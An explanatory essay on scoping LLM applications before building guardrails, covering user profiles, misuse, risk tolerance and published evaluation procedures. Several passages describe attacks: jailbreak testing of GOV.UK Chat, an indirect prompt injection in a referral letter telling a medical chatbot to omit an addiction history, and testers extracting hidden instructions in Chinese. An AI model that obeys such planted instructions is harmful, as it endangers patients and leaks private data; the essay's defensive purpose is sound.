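# Scoping before guardrails: use cases, misuse and risk tolerance in the safety evaluation of language models

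## What a team decides before it builds guardrails

In the safety evaluation of language models, scoping means writing down, before building protections into a product, who will use it and for what, how people could misuse it, and how much failure the team is willing to accept. The team uses those answers to decide which protections to build and how to test them. A poetry toy, a public advice service and a tool for hospital doctors can all run on the same language model, but a protection that suits one may be useless or even harmful in another.

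### The model and the application

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce, translate and summarise text. It takes in text and returns text. Most people use one only as part of a product, such as a chatbot, a search assistant or a writing aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the program itself and "system" for one or more models together with the components that make them usable. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. Under a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Developers mostly use "application" for the finished product built on a language model, including its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface.

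Most of these parts appear in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The system prompt is a set of written instructions, sent to the model with the user's message, that sets the tone and lists subjects to avoid. A knowledge base holds documents or records from outside the model. When a user asks a question, a search component finds the passages closest to it and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Tools let the model take actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or changing a booking. Filters screen users' messages before they reach the model and the model's responses before they reach users. The interface is what the user sees, often a web page or phone app.

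*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a technical record from the Government Digital Service, describes how the parts of the British government's chatbot work together to answer questions about published guidance. A user types a question into the GOV.UK phone app. A pattern check rejects the question and notifies the user if it finds a string shaped like a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type, because a greeting, a request for advice and a question about published guidance call for different replies. For a question about guidance, the system searches about 700,000 passages taken from roughly 100,000 government web pages. The full site has more than 700,000 pages, but the Service filters out documents that are likely to contain personal data or that do not suit a chatbot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes an answer from the retrieved passages.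 A second pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and any advice it should not contain before the user sees it, with links to the source pages.

The chatbot takes no actions and makes no decisions on anyone's behalf. The Service did not train or adjust the model, so almost everything specific to GOV.UK Chat is in the parts around the model. At the time of that record, the Service was testing the chatbot on at most 2,000 people for four weeks. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Service was opening access to every user of the app.

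The surrounding parts can also make a safe model less safe. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a model became less safe after a small change to the system prompt, a link to retrieved documents, or further training on harmless data. Goh and most of her colleagues work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, where they test each application as a closed box, sending in messages as a user would and judging only the responses.

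### Safeguards and guardrails

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Google's safety guide for developers who build on its Gemini models includes caps on how many queries one user may send, a drop-down list of prompts in place of a free text box, and human review of the model's output. It also includes limiting what the product does. For example, an email assistant that only expands a user's outline often poses a lower risk than one that writes the whole reply.

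A guardrail is a safeguard that checks or limits a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. GOV.UK Chat's pattern check for card numbers is an input filter, and its second pass over each draft answer is an output filter. Limits on actions matter once an application has tools. A shop's assistant, for example, might look up any order but pass every refund above £50 to a member of staff. An access check is a safeguard but not a guardrail, because it acts earlier, by controlling who can reach the model. Users of GOV.UK Chat sign in to the app with a government account called GOV.UK One Login. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* lists measuring use and keeping a conversation history as the purposes of the sign-in code, but signing in also makes the chatbot harder for a casual visitor to reach. Goh and colleagues argue that such a step can make attacks rarer without changing the model, so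 they do not treat a poor test score as proof that an application is unfit for release.

People in the field use "guardrail" loosely. IMDA applies it to the instructions in a system prompt, while the Government Digital Service reserves it for the two layers of checks that run before and after the model writes an answer. The narrower use is more helpful because an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter or a limit on actions operates regardless. Every filter still misses some harmful messages and blocks some legitimate ones (false refusals).

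### Benchmarks, red-teaming and evaluators

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. IMDA compares it to a school exam marked against an answer sheet. Goh and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,600 plain prompts and another 33,600 that combine the plain ones with known tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs actively try to make a system fail. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a red team can adapt its prompts after each answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GOV.UK Chat for jailbreaking, which means coaxing a chatbot past its safeguards. According to the Government Digital Service, the assessment found the chatbot resilient overall, though nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

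An evaluator is the person, classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or model that decides whether a test answer is safe. Evaluators go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A general-purpose classifier may pass a kind and sensible reply, even though the company, worried about its liability, wanted the chatbot to avoid the subject altogether. The classifier has applied its own standard correctly, but that standard doesn't take into account what the application is for. Goh and colleagues therefore want teams to check the evaluator too, ideally against human judgements.

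Similarly, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of their effect on people and other systems. A team may establish that a model can supply dangerous information and still not know whether it would help anyone who meant harm, since the same information may be easy to find elsewhere.

### Three questions and a written scope

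Safeguards and tests both depend on facts about the product that a team has to collect for itself. During scoping, the team collects them by answering three questions: who will use the application and for what, how people could misuse it, and how much failure is acceptable.

To learn about users, Google recommends interviewing a mix of prospective users, running a survey and looking at how people use similar products. The people at risk may not be the users. In IMDA's example, doctors use a diagnostic tool, but its errors affect patients. The application's purpose matters as much, because it determines which answers count as failures. GovTech treats unqualified medical advice as a risk for government chatbots, but Goh and colleagues would exempt a chatbot that teaches biology from the medical tests, since users expect it to deal with medical content.

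Misuse is deliberate or careless use of an application that causes harm its makers did not intend. An application that is misused more often does not necessarily do more damage. Google compares a haiku generator, made for fun, with a tool that summarises legal documents for law firms. The generator can probably do less damage, but a wider public may play with it, so it may well attract more people who try to break it and more who get a bad result by accident.

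Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of failure that those responsible accept for an application. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a maker of aerospace parts may worry little about hateful language but a great deal about a wrong technical detail, while a company that offers a virtual companion may tolerate the occasional invented fact but no hateful content. Both Google and IMDA advise teams to set the acceptable level before they test, usually as a pass mark on a particular test. IMDA worries that a team that has already seen its results will be tempted to change the pass mark to fit them.

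The scope is a written account of the application's users, purposes, setting, likely misuse and risk tolerance. User profiles describe each kind of user and the circumstances that change what is safe for them. The setting covers where the application runs, which other systems it connects to, and whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Threat profiles record who might misuse the application, the steps they would need to take, what the model adds to each step and the harm that could result. A team doesn't have to invent the format, because bodies such as IMDA and NIST, the US standards agency, have published procedures for fitting an assessment to an organisation's own product and goals. NIST's appear in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

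A reader can piece together much of a scope for GOV.UK Chat from the Government Digital Service's public record. The users are members of the public who have the phone app. They use the chatbot directly, without an official's help, to find and understand published guidance. The likely misuse is jailbreaking. The record has less on risk tolerance, which may be the hardest part of a scope to write because someone has to commit to a number. The Service warns users that answers may be inaccurate and urges them to check the linked pages, but it gives no figure for how many wrong answers it would accept.

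### A housing-benefit chatbot

In an invented example, a housing-benefit office, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, runs a public chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month. In 1,000 of them (1%), somebody tries to get the chatbot to do something it should not, and 500 (0.5%) come from people in acute distress. A safeguard that the office applies to every conversation because of either group will therefore run mostly on conversations that belong to neither.

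### Where to start

People disagree about whether the office should begin with the three questions. On the scope-first view, it should, and its safeguards and tests should follow from the answers. On the common-baseline view, the office should first meet a set of requirements that apply to every product, then adapt them. On the learn-from-use view, it should rely mostly on outputs and logs, letting a limited number of people use the chatbot, reading what happens, and fixing what goes wrong. Practitioners mix these views. IMDA says no single baseline can fit every application, but it still recommends shared benchmarks for common situations. The Government Digital Service judged its changes to GOV.UK Chat against six criteria, but it credits close reading of the outputs for the real improvements.

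## The case for scoping first

### One output, two settings

Until a team has defined the setting in which a model will be used, it can't tell a failure from a success, so it has no basis for choosing safeguards or scoring a test. Google tells developers that an application that writes essays about real events needs more care over misinformation than one that makes up stories for entertainment. Both applications could run on the same model and produce the same sentence placing a famous battle in the wrong century. That error is harmless in a fantasy story but spoils a history essay, so nobody could mark the sentence as safe or unsafe without knowing which application it came from.

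Engineers in older fields already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which safety engineers assess for stated conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Most safety work on the largest language models is "upstream" in the paper's terms, because it covers concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A team that builds an application knows roughly how it will be used, and can assess its safety for those conditions.

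The verdicts can differ a great deal between applications. Goh and colleagues contrast an aerospace manufacturer, which fears wrong technical details, with a companion company, which fears hateful remarks. They score an application by the share of test prompts it answers safely. Suppose a test has 100 prompts about technical facts and 100 that try to provoke hateful remarks. Chatbot A gets ten facts wrong and never says anything hateful. Chatbot B gets every fact right and makes ten hateful remarks. Both score 95%, so the score doesn't help either company choose between them. The manufacturer should reject A and might accept B, while the companion company should do the opposite.

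The contrast is slightly oversimplified. The manufacturer's staff would also object to abuse from a chatbot, and a lonely person who asks a companion chatbot about medicines could be harmed by an invented answer. Scoping will more often change how much weight a team gives a failure than allow the team to ignore it.

Some failures arise only in a particular field. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes a medical report that mentioned a collateral ligament, a band of tissue at the side of a joint. The model interpreted "collateral" in its financial sense, and all of its later analysis was wrong. A team is unlikely to look for that mistake unless it has noted that its application will process medical reports.

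### What a model cannot know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model may lack the facts that separate a good use from misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the email never sees. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. Any looser rule will let some phishing through and block some honest marketing.

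They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering. They add that the dangerous information is already on the internet and that the practical work is the hard part. That judgement concerns the models of early 2024, but the point about ordinary questions doesn't depend on it. On disinformation, they cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. A model that never wrote anything false could still supply accurate summaries for a propagandist to put in a misleading context.

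Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse. They think the argument is weaker for bias, accidents and prompt injection (hostile text that overrides a model's instructions). They exclude people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study the model itself. They also allow exceptions within misuse. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children in every setting, because such images are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They still see some use in red-teaming.

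Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception, but they changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. It can therefore refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Many developers choose that restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas a ban on writing emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the necessary context in both cases, but a ban on emails would deprive users of far more.

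This comparison of drawbacks is the essay's strongest support for scoping. An application team may be no better than the model at predicting what a user will do with an email, but it knows whether its users need the application to write emails at all. A general assistant would be severely limited without that ability, but the housing-benefit chatbot would lose almost nothing, because its users come to ask about their rent. So once the office has written down the chatbot's purpose, it can add a blanket refusal to write emails as a safeguard.

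Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that most defences against misuse should sit where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses do. Few application teams control those places. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but holds that some protections belong in the model. An application team can agree with both. It needs to know its setting to judge which protections it must add itself and which it can leave to others.

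### The order of steps in five procedures

Published procedures mostly put some form of scoping before testing. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation sets out the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect, and should then know enough to decide whether to build it. Testing comes under Measure. NIST allows any order but expects most organisations to start with Map once they have settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists a planned revision that would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision would change which harms the Framework names but not the order of work.

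NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, starts even earlier. It sets seven objectives, mainly for companies that develop general-purpose models. The first is to identify potential misuse before developing the model. Since there is nothing to test yet, NIST suggests estimating the new model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and drawing up threat profiles before training starts. The company then plans how to manage the risks, protects the model from unauthorised access, measures the risk, puts safeguards in place before release, monitors for misuse and discloses what it has done.

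AI 800-1 still appears to be a draft. NIST announced the second version in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and took further comments until 15 March 2025. It has since moved on to other documents, and in November 2026 it opened comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft in a new series about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. A team can borrow the order of work in AI 800-1, but shouldn't cite it as settled American guidance.

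The UK AI Security Institute recommends five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind, and what assumptions it is making. It can base the requirements on its own usage policy, so a ban on using the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. These steps deal only with misuse, so a team that followed them would still have to find out who its legitimate users are and how a false refusal would harm them.

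Google gives application developers four steps: understand the risks, make adjustments, test, and monitor use. IMDA's Starter Kit has three: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and assess the results.

| Procedure | Main audience | Work that comes first | When the team chooses safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Purpose, setting and people affected | Usually after Map and Measure |
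| NIST's AI 800-1 | Developers of general-purpose models | Likely abilities, threat profiles and estimates of risk | In a plan that follows the first risk estimates |
| UK AISI's five steps | Developers of the most advanced models | Requirements that the safeguards must meet | Straight after stating the requirements |
| Google's guide | Developers who build on Gemini models | Users and possible harms | Before testing, then again after each round of tests |
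| IMDA's Starter Kit | Teams that test applications | Relevant risks and thresholds | Before the procedure begins |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedures are not independent. Google refers developers to NIST's Framework for more detail, IMDA aligned the Starter Kit with the Framework's Measure function, and NIST recommends the Framework alongside AI 800-1. All five also record only what experienced people recommend. A comparison between teams that scoped early and teams that scoped late would be stronger evidence.

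### Before testing or before building

Unlike the others, the Starter Kit applies at the testing stage of a software project, which IMDA places after planning, design and development. By then the team has built the application, guardrails included. A team that follows the Starter Kit exactly will set its pass marks before it sees any results, but it will already have chosen its guardrails on some other basis. It can therefore satisfy IMDA without meeting the stricter demand of scoping before it builds. IMDA says in a footnote that the same considerations can help teams think ahead about safety at earlier stages. Goh and colleagues, who have so far tested chatbots close to release, also hope to move some of their testing into the design stage.

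AI 800-1 calls for identifying misuse before development, but it assigns that task to the developer of the underlying model, so it offers application teams less support for scoping first than it appears to. NIST tells application developers to start from what the model's developer has shared with them, and to pay particular attention to the objectives on safeguards before release and monitoring afterwards. For a team that builds on somebody else's model, the best support for scoping before building comes from NIST's older Framework and Google's guide.

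IMDA describes one company that used an early list of risks to shape its guardrails. CREX, a start-up, was developing a platform that turns invoices, purchase records and electricity bills into reports on hotels' carbon emissions, and it didn't know where to begin with safety. It first wrote down how people would use the platform, then asked what could go wrong in each use. It ranked wrong emissions figures as the top risk, because the product's main purpose is to provide accurate ones. The company also worried that someone might manipulate the platform into reporting zero emissions, and that it might leak customers' data. An off-the-shelf filter for hateful language would not have addressed any of these risks. IMDA helped to guide the work, so its account is not independent, but the case shows how quickly a team can see that it needs different guardrails once it lists a few uses.

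### What a team can still change

Early scoping is useful mainly because the team can still change the product. IMDA lists features of an application that make harm more severe or more likely. Harm tends to spread further when the application is open to the public or connected to other systems. It becomes more likely when the application acts without human oversight, accepts any input a user types, or produces more output than anyone can review. Most of these features are design decisions, and at the planning stage the team can still choose a narrower task or add human review, as Google suggests. By the testing stage, it will usually take the design as given and test more thoroughly to compensate.

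Suppose the housing-benefit office is considering giving the chatbot a tool to change the bank account that receives a claimant's benefit. If all 1,000 of the monthly attempts to make the chatbot misbehave targeted this tool and a filter stopped 95%, 50 would get through, and the office could send up to 50 payments a month to the wrong account. If the office leaves the tool out and asks claimants to contact a member of staff, the same 50 attempts would produce nothing worse than an unsuitable reply. The office could also keep the tool but require users to sign in and staff to approve each change.

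The office can still choose any of these options after launch, but they will be harder to carry out. Claimants will be used to changing their details through the chatbot, and the office may have moved staff to other work. Improving the filter will look easier than removing the tool, even though a filter that stopped 98% of attempts would still let 20 out of 1,000 through.

Scoping early also helps with testing. Google points out that if a team sets its minimum safety levels in advance, it can collect test prompts for the failures it cares about most. Otherwise, it may start with whatever prompts are available and find out late that they measure something else.

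### What early scoping costs

A scope written before the product exists is partly guesswork. In AI 800-1, NIST explains why misuse is hard to anticipate. People use general-purpose models in ways the developers never considered, and nobody can predict a new model's abilities very precisely. Few organisations can realistically imitate a determined attacker, and expertise on subjects such as biological weapons is scarce and closely guarded.

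An application team avoids some of this because it is usually choosing an existing model for a known purpose and can try the model out before committing. It can't test what its users will ask in the same way. If the housing-benefit office plans for questions about rent and many claimants write about debt and eviction, it will have built safeguards for the wrong questions.

NIST and Google both treat scoping as ongoing work. NIST wants developers to update their threat profiles and planned safeguards as evidence of real misuse comes in. Google recommends gathering user feedback, especially where people use the product in ways the team did not expect. Scoping first therefore means writing a first version that the team expects to correct. The team may wrongly treat that version as finished, particularly if managers have already approved a budget and a design based on it.

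Scoping also takes staff away from other work. Goh and colleagues recommend that legal, product, technical and compliance staff all check the list of risks, which is reasonable for a government chatbot but excessive for a simple tool like a haiku generator. To keep the list short, they suggest listing two risks separately only if the team would respond to them differently. A team could use the same rule to decide when to stop scoping. The housing-benefit office, for example, should start building if it can't name a safeguard, test or pass mark that another week of interviews might change.

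## Describing the users and the setting

### Usage scenarios and the people in them

A team can start scoping by listing what people will do with the application. IMDA calls these usage scenarios and derives them from the application's purpose and features. The scenario "Answers questions about housing benefit" is too broad, because a landlord asking when a payment will arrive and a tenant asking about a missed deadline need different things.

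For each scenario, the team records who types the question and who bears the consequences of the answer. Suppose a housing officer's chatbot leaves a child out of a summary, and a claimant loses money as a result. The claimant may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and so can't report the error. Interviews with users will miss people like this. One way to find them is to ask who would complain if the answer were wrong.

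IMDA then checks each scenario against five common risks: inaccurate or invented content, biased decisions, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts (messages written to override an application's safety measures). A risk is worth testing thoroughly if a bad output could damage the organisation's reputation, break the law, or affect people's safety or life chances. A team can also start from a long published list of risks and rate each one. IMDA thinks this gives more reassurance in high-stakes uses, and that starting from what matters to the people affected is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices later.

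### What the system can reach and do

The scope also covers the setting. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a deployment by six elements, S = (M, C, D, T, A, H). M is the model. C is the context pipeline, which assembles the instructions and other text the model receives. D is the data the system can read, T is its tools, A is the authority people have delegated to it, and H is human oversight, including plans for handling incidents. Tools and authority are separate elements because a tool that drafts a change of bank details for staff to approve has much less authority than one that makes the change.

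Suppose the housing-benefit chatbot runs on a model bought from a supplier, reads only published guidance and has no tools. Nobody checks its answers before users see them, but staff review a sample each week. Changing any one part of this setup creates a new problem.

| Element | Change | What could now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The office trains it further on old case letters | It may repeat personal details from the letters |
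| Context | Users can upload letters | The model may follow instructions hidden in a letter |
| Data | The chatbot can search claimants' records | One claimant may see another's income or address |
| Tools | The chatbot can send emails | Private information may go to the wrong person |
| Authority | The chatbot can change bank details without approval | Benefit may go to the wrong account |
| Oversight | Staff stop reviewing the weekly sample | An error may continue for months |

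These features are riskier in combination. If the office let the chatbot accept uploads, read the records and send email, a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter could make it send somebody's records to a stranger. Natanzi and Tang consider risks most urgent when a system combines untrusted text, private data and external actions. They rate a public chatbot without tools as medium priority and an agent that handles email, calendars and web browsing as high priority. These ratings are their own judgement, and they expect teams to adjust them.

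They also write risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure, F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences (D stood for the data earlier), and O is how well the organisation can reconstruct an incident. They don't define f, so nobody can calculate a score, but a team can use the five factors as a checklist.

### Severity and likelihood

None of the six elements describes the users, but IMDA includes users among its factors for severity and likelihood. The examples in this table are invented.

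| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: domain | Museum opening hours | Medical treatment |
| Severity: people affected | Adults who can easily check the answer | Children, or people in distress |
| Severity: exposure | A dozen trained staff | The general public |
| Severity: connected systems | None | Payments or patient records |
| Likelihood: oversight | A person approves each output | Outputs take effect automatically |
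| Likelihood: volume of output | Ten reports a day | Thousands of reports a day |
| Likelihood: fine-tuning | The developer's original model | A model with further training |
| Likelihood: open-endedness | A menu of questions | Free text |
| Likelihood: complexity | Looking up one rule | Applying several rules to unclear facts |

IMDA also suggests using the model developer's own test results to judge likelihood. It doesn't weight the factors, so a team has to decide how much each one counts. Some factors also interact. Human oversight, for example, lowers the likelihood of harm only while the reviewer has enough time. A nurse who checks ten summaries a day may catch a missing allergy, but one who has to check 200 will get tired and begin to trust them.

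### When an internal tool is not safe from attack

IMDA uses the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice on how urgently patients need care and what kind they need. In a summary, the chatbot might leave out something important or invent a condition. In triage, it might misread the symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment, or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. IMDA therefore selects inaccuracy as a risk for both scenarios and bias as a risk for triage. It suggests that data leaks and adversarial prompts could matter less because the chatbot is internal.

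Many teams could make the same judgement. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a summary of a pilot that matched companies with specialist testers, 12 of the 17 applications served internal users. Direct attacks should be rarer in such applications because staff could lose their jobs and strangers can't type into the chatbot, but "internal" describes only who types the questions.

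The text the chatbot reads may come from anywhere. A patient who wants a stronger painkiller could add a line to a letter telling the model to leave a history of addiction out of the summary. A doctor who innocently asked for that summary would then get a dangerous one. This is an indirect prompt injection, and IMDA warns elsewhere in the Starter Kit that defences against hostile users may not stop it. The judgement therefore no longer holds once the chatbot reads referral letters, emails or web pages that outsiders can influence.

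It also fails if staff have different access rights. A receptionist may be allowed to use the chatbot but not to read psychiatric notes. IMDA reports on a manufacturer whose internal chatbot gave employees product information. Vulcan, a testing company, tried to extract confidential specifications and the chatbot's hidden instructions, and found that guardrails that held in English could fail in Chinese. The search component made answers more relevant but also gave the chatbot more information it could leak. Natanzi and Tang recommend checking a user's permissions before the search, so that the model never receives documents the user isn't allowed to see.

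IMDA advises teams to run a few simple tests even for risks they consider minor. But at the manufacturer, such tests might have found nothing if they were in English. The team needs to know which languages the staff use before it can choose even a small test set.

Finally, an internal tool may later be opened to outside users. If the hospital starts letting patients describe their own symptoms to the triage chatbot, the original reason for giving attacks less weight no longer applies, and the team should repeat the assessment.

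### The same advice for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They chose two domains, health and personal finance, and four themes in each, such as debt, buying a home, weight management and mental health. A language model drafted questions that anybody might ask from Reddit posts, and the researchers kept six per theme, 48 in all, including how to decide between paying off debt and investing.

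They then recruited professionals who reported experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 factors, including age, income, debt, health, family situation and technical literacy. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as low income, illness and isolation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme.

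GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without access to any profile. OpenAI's o3 rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it. It rated them once for a generic user and again for the people in the profiles. The mean scores were as follows.

| Domain and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
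|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

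One of the profiles is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every fortnight. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but for her it could trigger a relapse. The answer also recommended that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional, but only at the end.

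A second case is less convincing. A father of two who earns $18,000 a year from irregular work, with $3,500 of expensive credit card debt and no savings, asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object to the advice to put the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than his debt costs him. But the account was only meant to hold the money while he decided, and the next step was to pay off high-interest debt. Their other objection, that he might give up when faced with a list of unfamiliar financial products, is stronger.

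Users could avoid some of this, but not all, by describing their circumstances. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question. They chose the facts either by asking ten professionals per theme which ones mattered most for safe advice, or by asking 100 regular users of language models per theme which ones they would be most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average in health and 3.75 in finance, and the choice of list made no significant difference. With five facts chosen by professionals, the gap between the two kinds of score for highly vulnerable users shrank from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance, and from about 2.2 to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health.

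These numbers need considerable caution, mainly because a model judged the answers and the researchers did not validate its scores against human experts on a large scale. They explain that experts would have needed extensive training to rate the answers consistently. The model's instructions also allowed it to score an answer one point lower than its scoring rules suggested for a highly vulnerable user, and one point higher for a user of low vulnerability. Up to half of the two-point fall could come from these instructions. Some fall was also to be expected because the professionals had designed the profiles around the risks of bad advice.

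The profiles are also not a representative sample of users, people only predicted what they would disclose, and every test consisted of one question and one answer, whereas a real chatbot can ask a question back. The direction of the result is believable because the anorexia case makes sense without any score, but "two points" is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. A team writing a scope can apply the result by listing the circumstances that would make a normal answer harmful and giving that list to whoever judges the answers.

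### Finding out who the users are

A team can find out what kinds of people use its application through research, which intrudes on relatively few people. If it needs to know which kind of person is using the application at a given moment, it usually has to collect information about every user.

To learn about its users, a team can add professionals such as debt advisers and nurses to the interviews and surveys that Google recommends, because they know about clients who would never volunteer for a survey. However, when Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank the facts that matter for safe advice, the professionals agreed closely on debt (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) but very little on substance use (0.15). A team that consults only one expert may therefore get an opinion that others in the field do not share.

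Conversation logs from a trial or after launch show what people ask, including requests the team never expected. They show less about who is asking, since many people don't mention their age or health. Logs also contain details of income, illness and family trouble. Natanzi and Tang recommend collecting as little data as possible, restricting who can read it, removing sensitive details and limiting how long the organisation keeps it.

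Some companies now estimate each user's age. *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, its general-purpose chatbot: how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person discusses. In August 2026, the company began moving everyone it believes to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

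The age estimate can override the date of birth a user gave, and it is sometimes wrong. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults had been given the teenage restrictions and saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy. To remove the restrictions, a misjudged adult sends a live selfie, a government identity document or both to Persona, an outside company, and so gives up more privacy than an adult the system judged correctly. OpenAI states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

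Age is also a rough guide to vulnerability. The teenage version is meant to reduce content that promotes unhealthy dieting, which might help the 17-year-old in the anorexia case, but a 25-year-old woman with the same history would get the adult version. Knowing a user's age also doesn't guarantee that the system will detect a crisis. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, an American children's media organisation. A tester posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, and the parent received no alert. Conversations of up to an hour on other accounts didn't trigger alerts either.

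Identity checks go further. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users of its chatbot may have to show a government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, in a few situations, such as when they want to use certain capabilities. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy, due to start on 8 July, that also covers templates of facial geometry. Anthropic told reporters that the policy applied to a small number of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Anthropic also uses Persona, which users have criticised for how long it keeps data. A team can use an identity document to establish who someone is and how old they are, but not whether that person is desperate, confused or hostile.

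The housing-benefit office has little reason to go this far. The published rules are the same for everyone, so the office needs to identify users only if the chatbot will show or change a personal record. Asking for identification earlier could do harm, because a claimant who has taken a part-time job and is afraid of losing benefit may not ask about it if the office can see who is asking. The chatbot can instead ask for the one fact that changes the answer, such as whether the user has received an eviction notice.

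### User profiles for the housing-benefit office

After talking to its own staff and to local debt advisers, the office might write these profiles.

| User | Circumstances that change what is safe | What the answer needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant with a routine question | Can wait a few days and check the linked page | Give the rule and the link |
| Claimant in acute distress | May lose their home within days, or may be at risk of self-harm | Put urgent help first and keep the rest short |
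| Claimant who reads little English | May misunderstand an exception or a deadline | Use plain words and offer an interpreter |
| Relative or support worker | Asks for someone else and may not know all the facts | Say which facts to check with the claimant |
| Landlord | Wants to know about a tenant's claim | Explain the general rules without revealing anything about the tenant |

The scope should also name the claimants' children, who will never use the chatbot but will move out with their parents if a claim fails.

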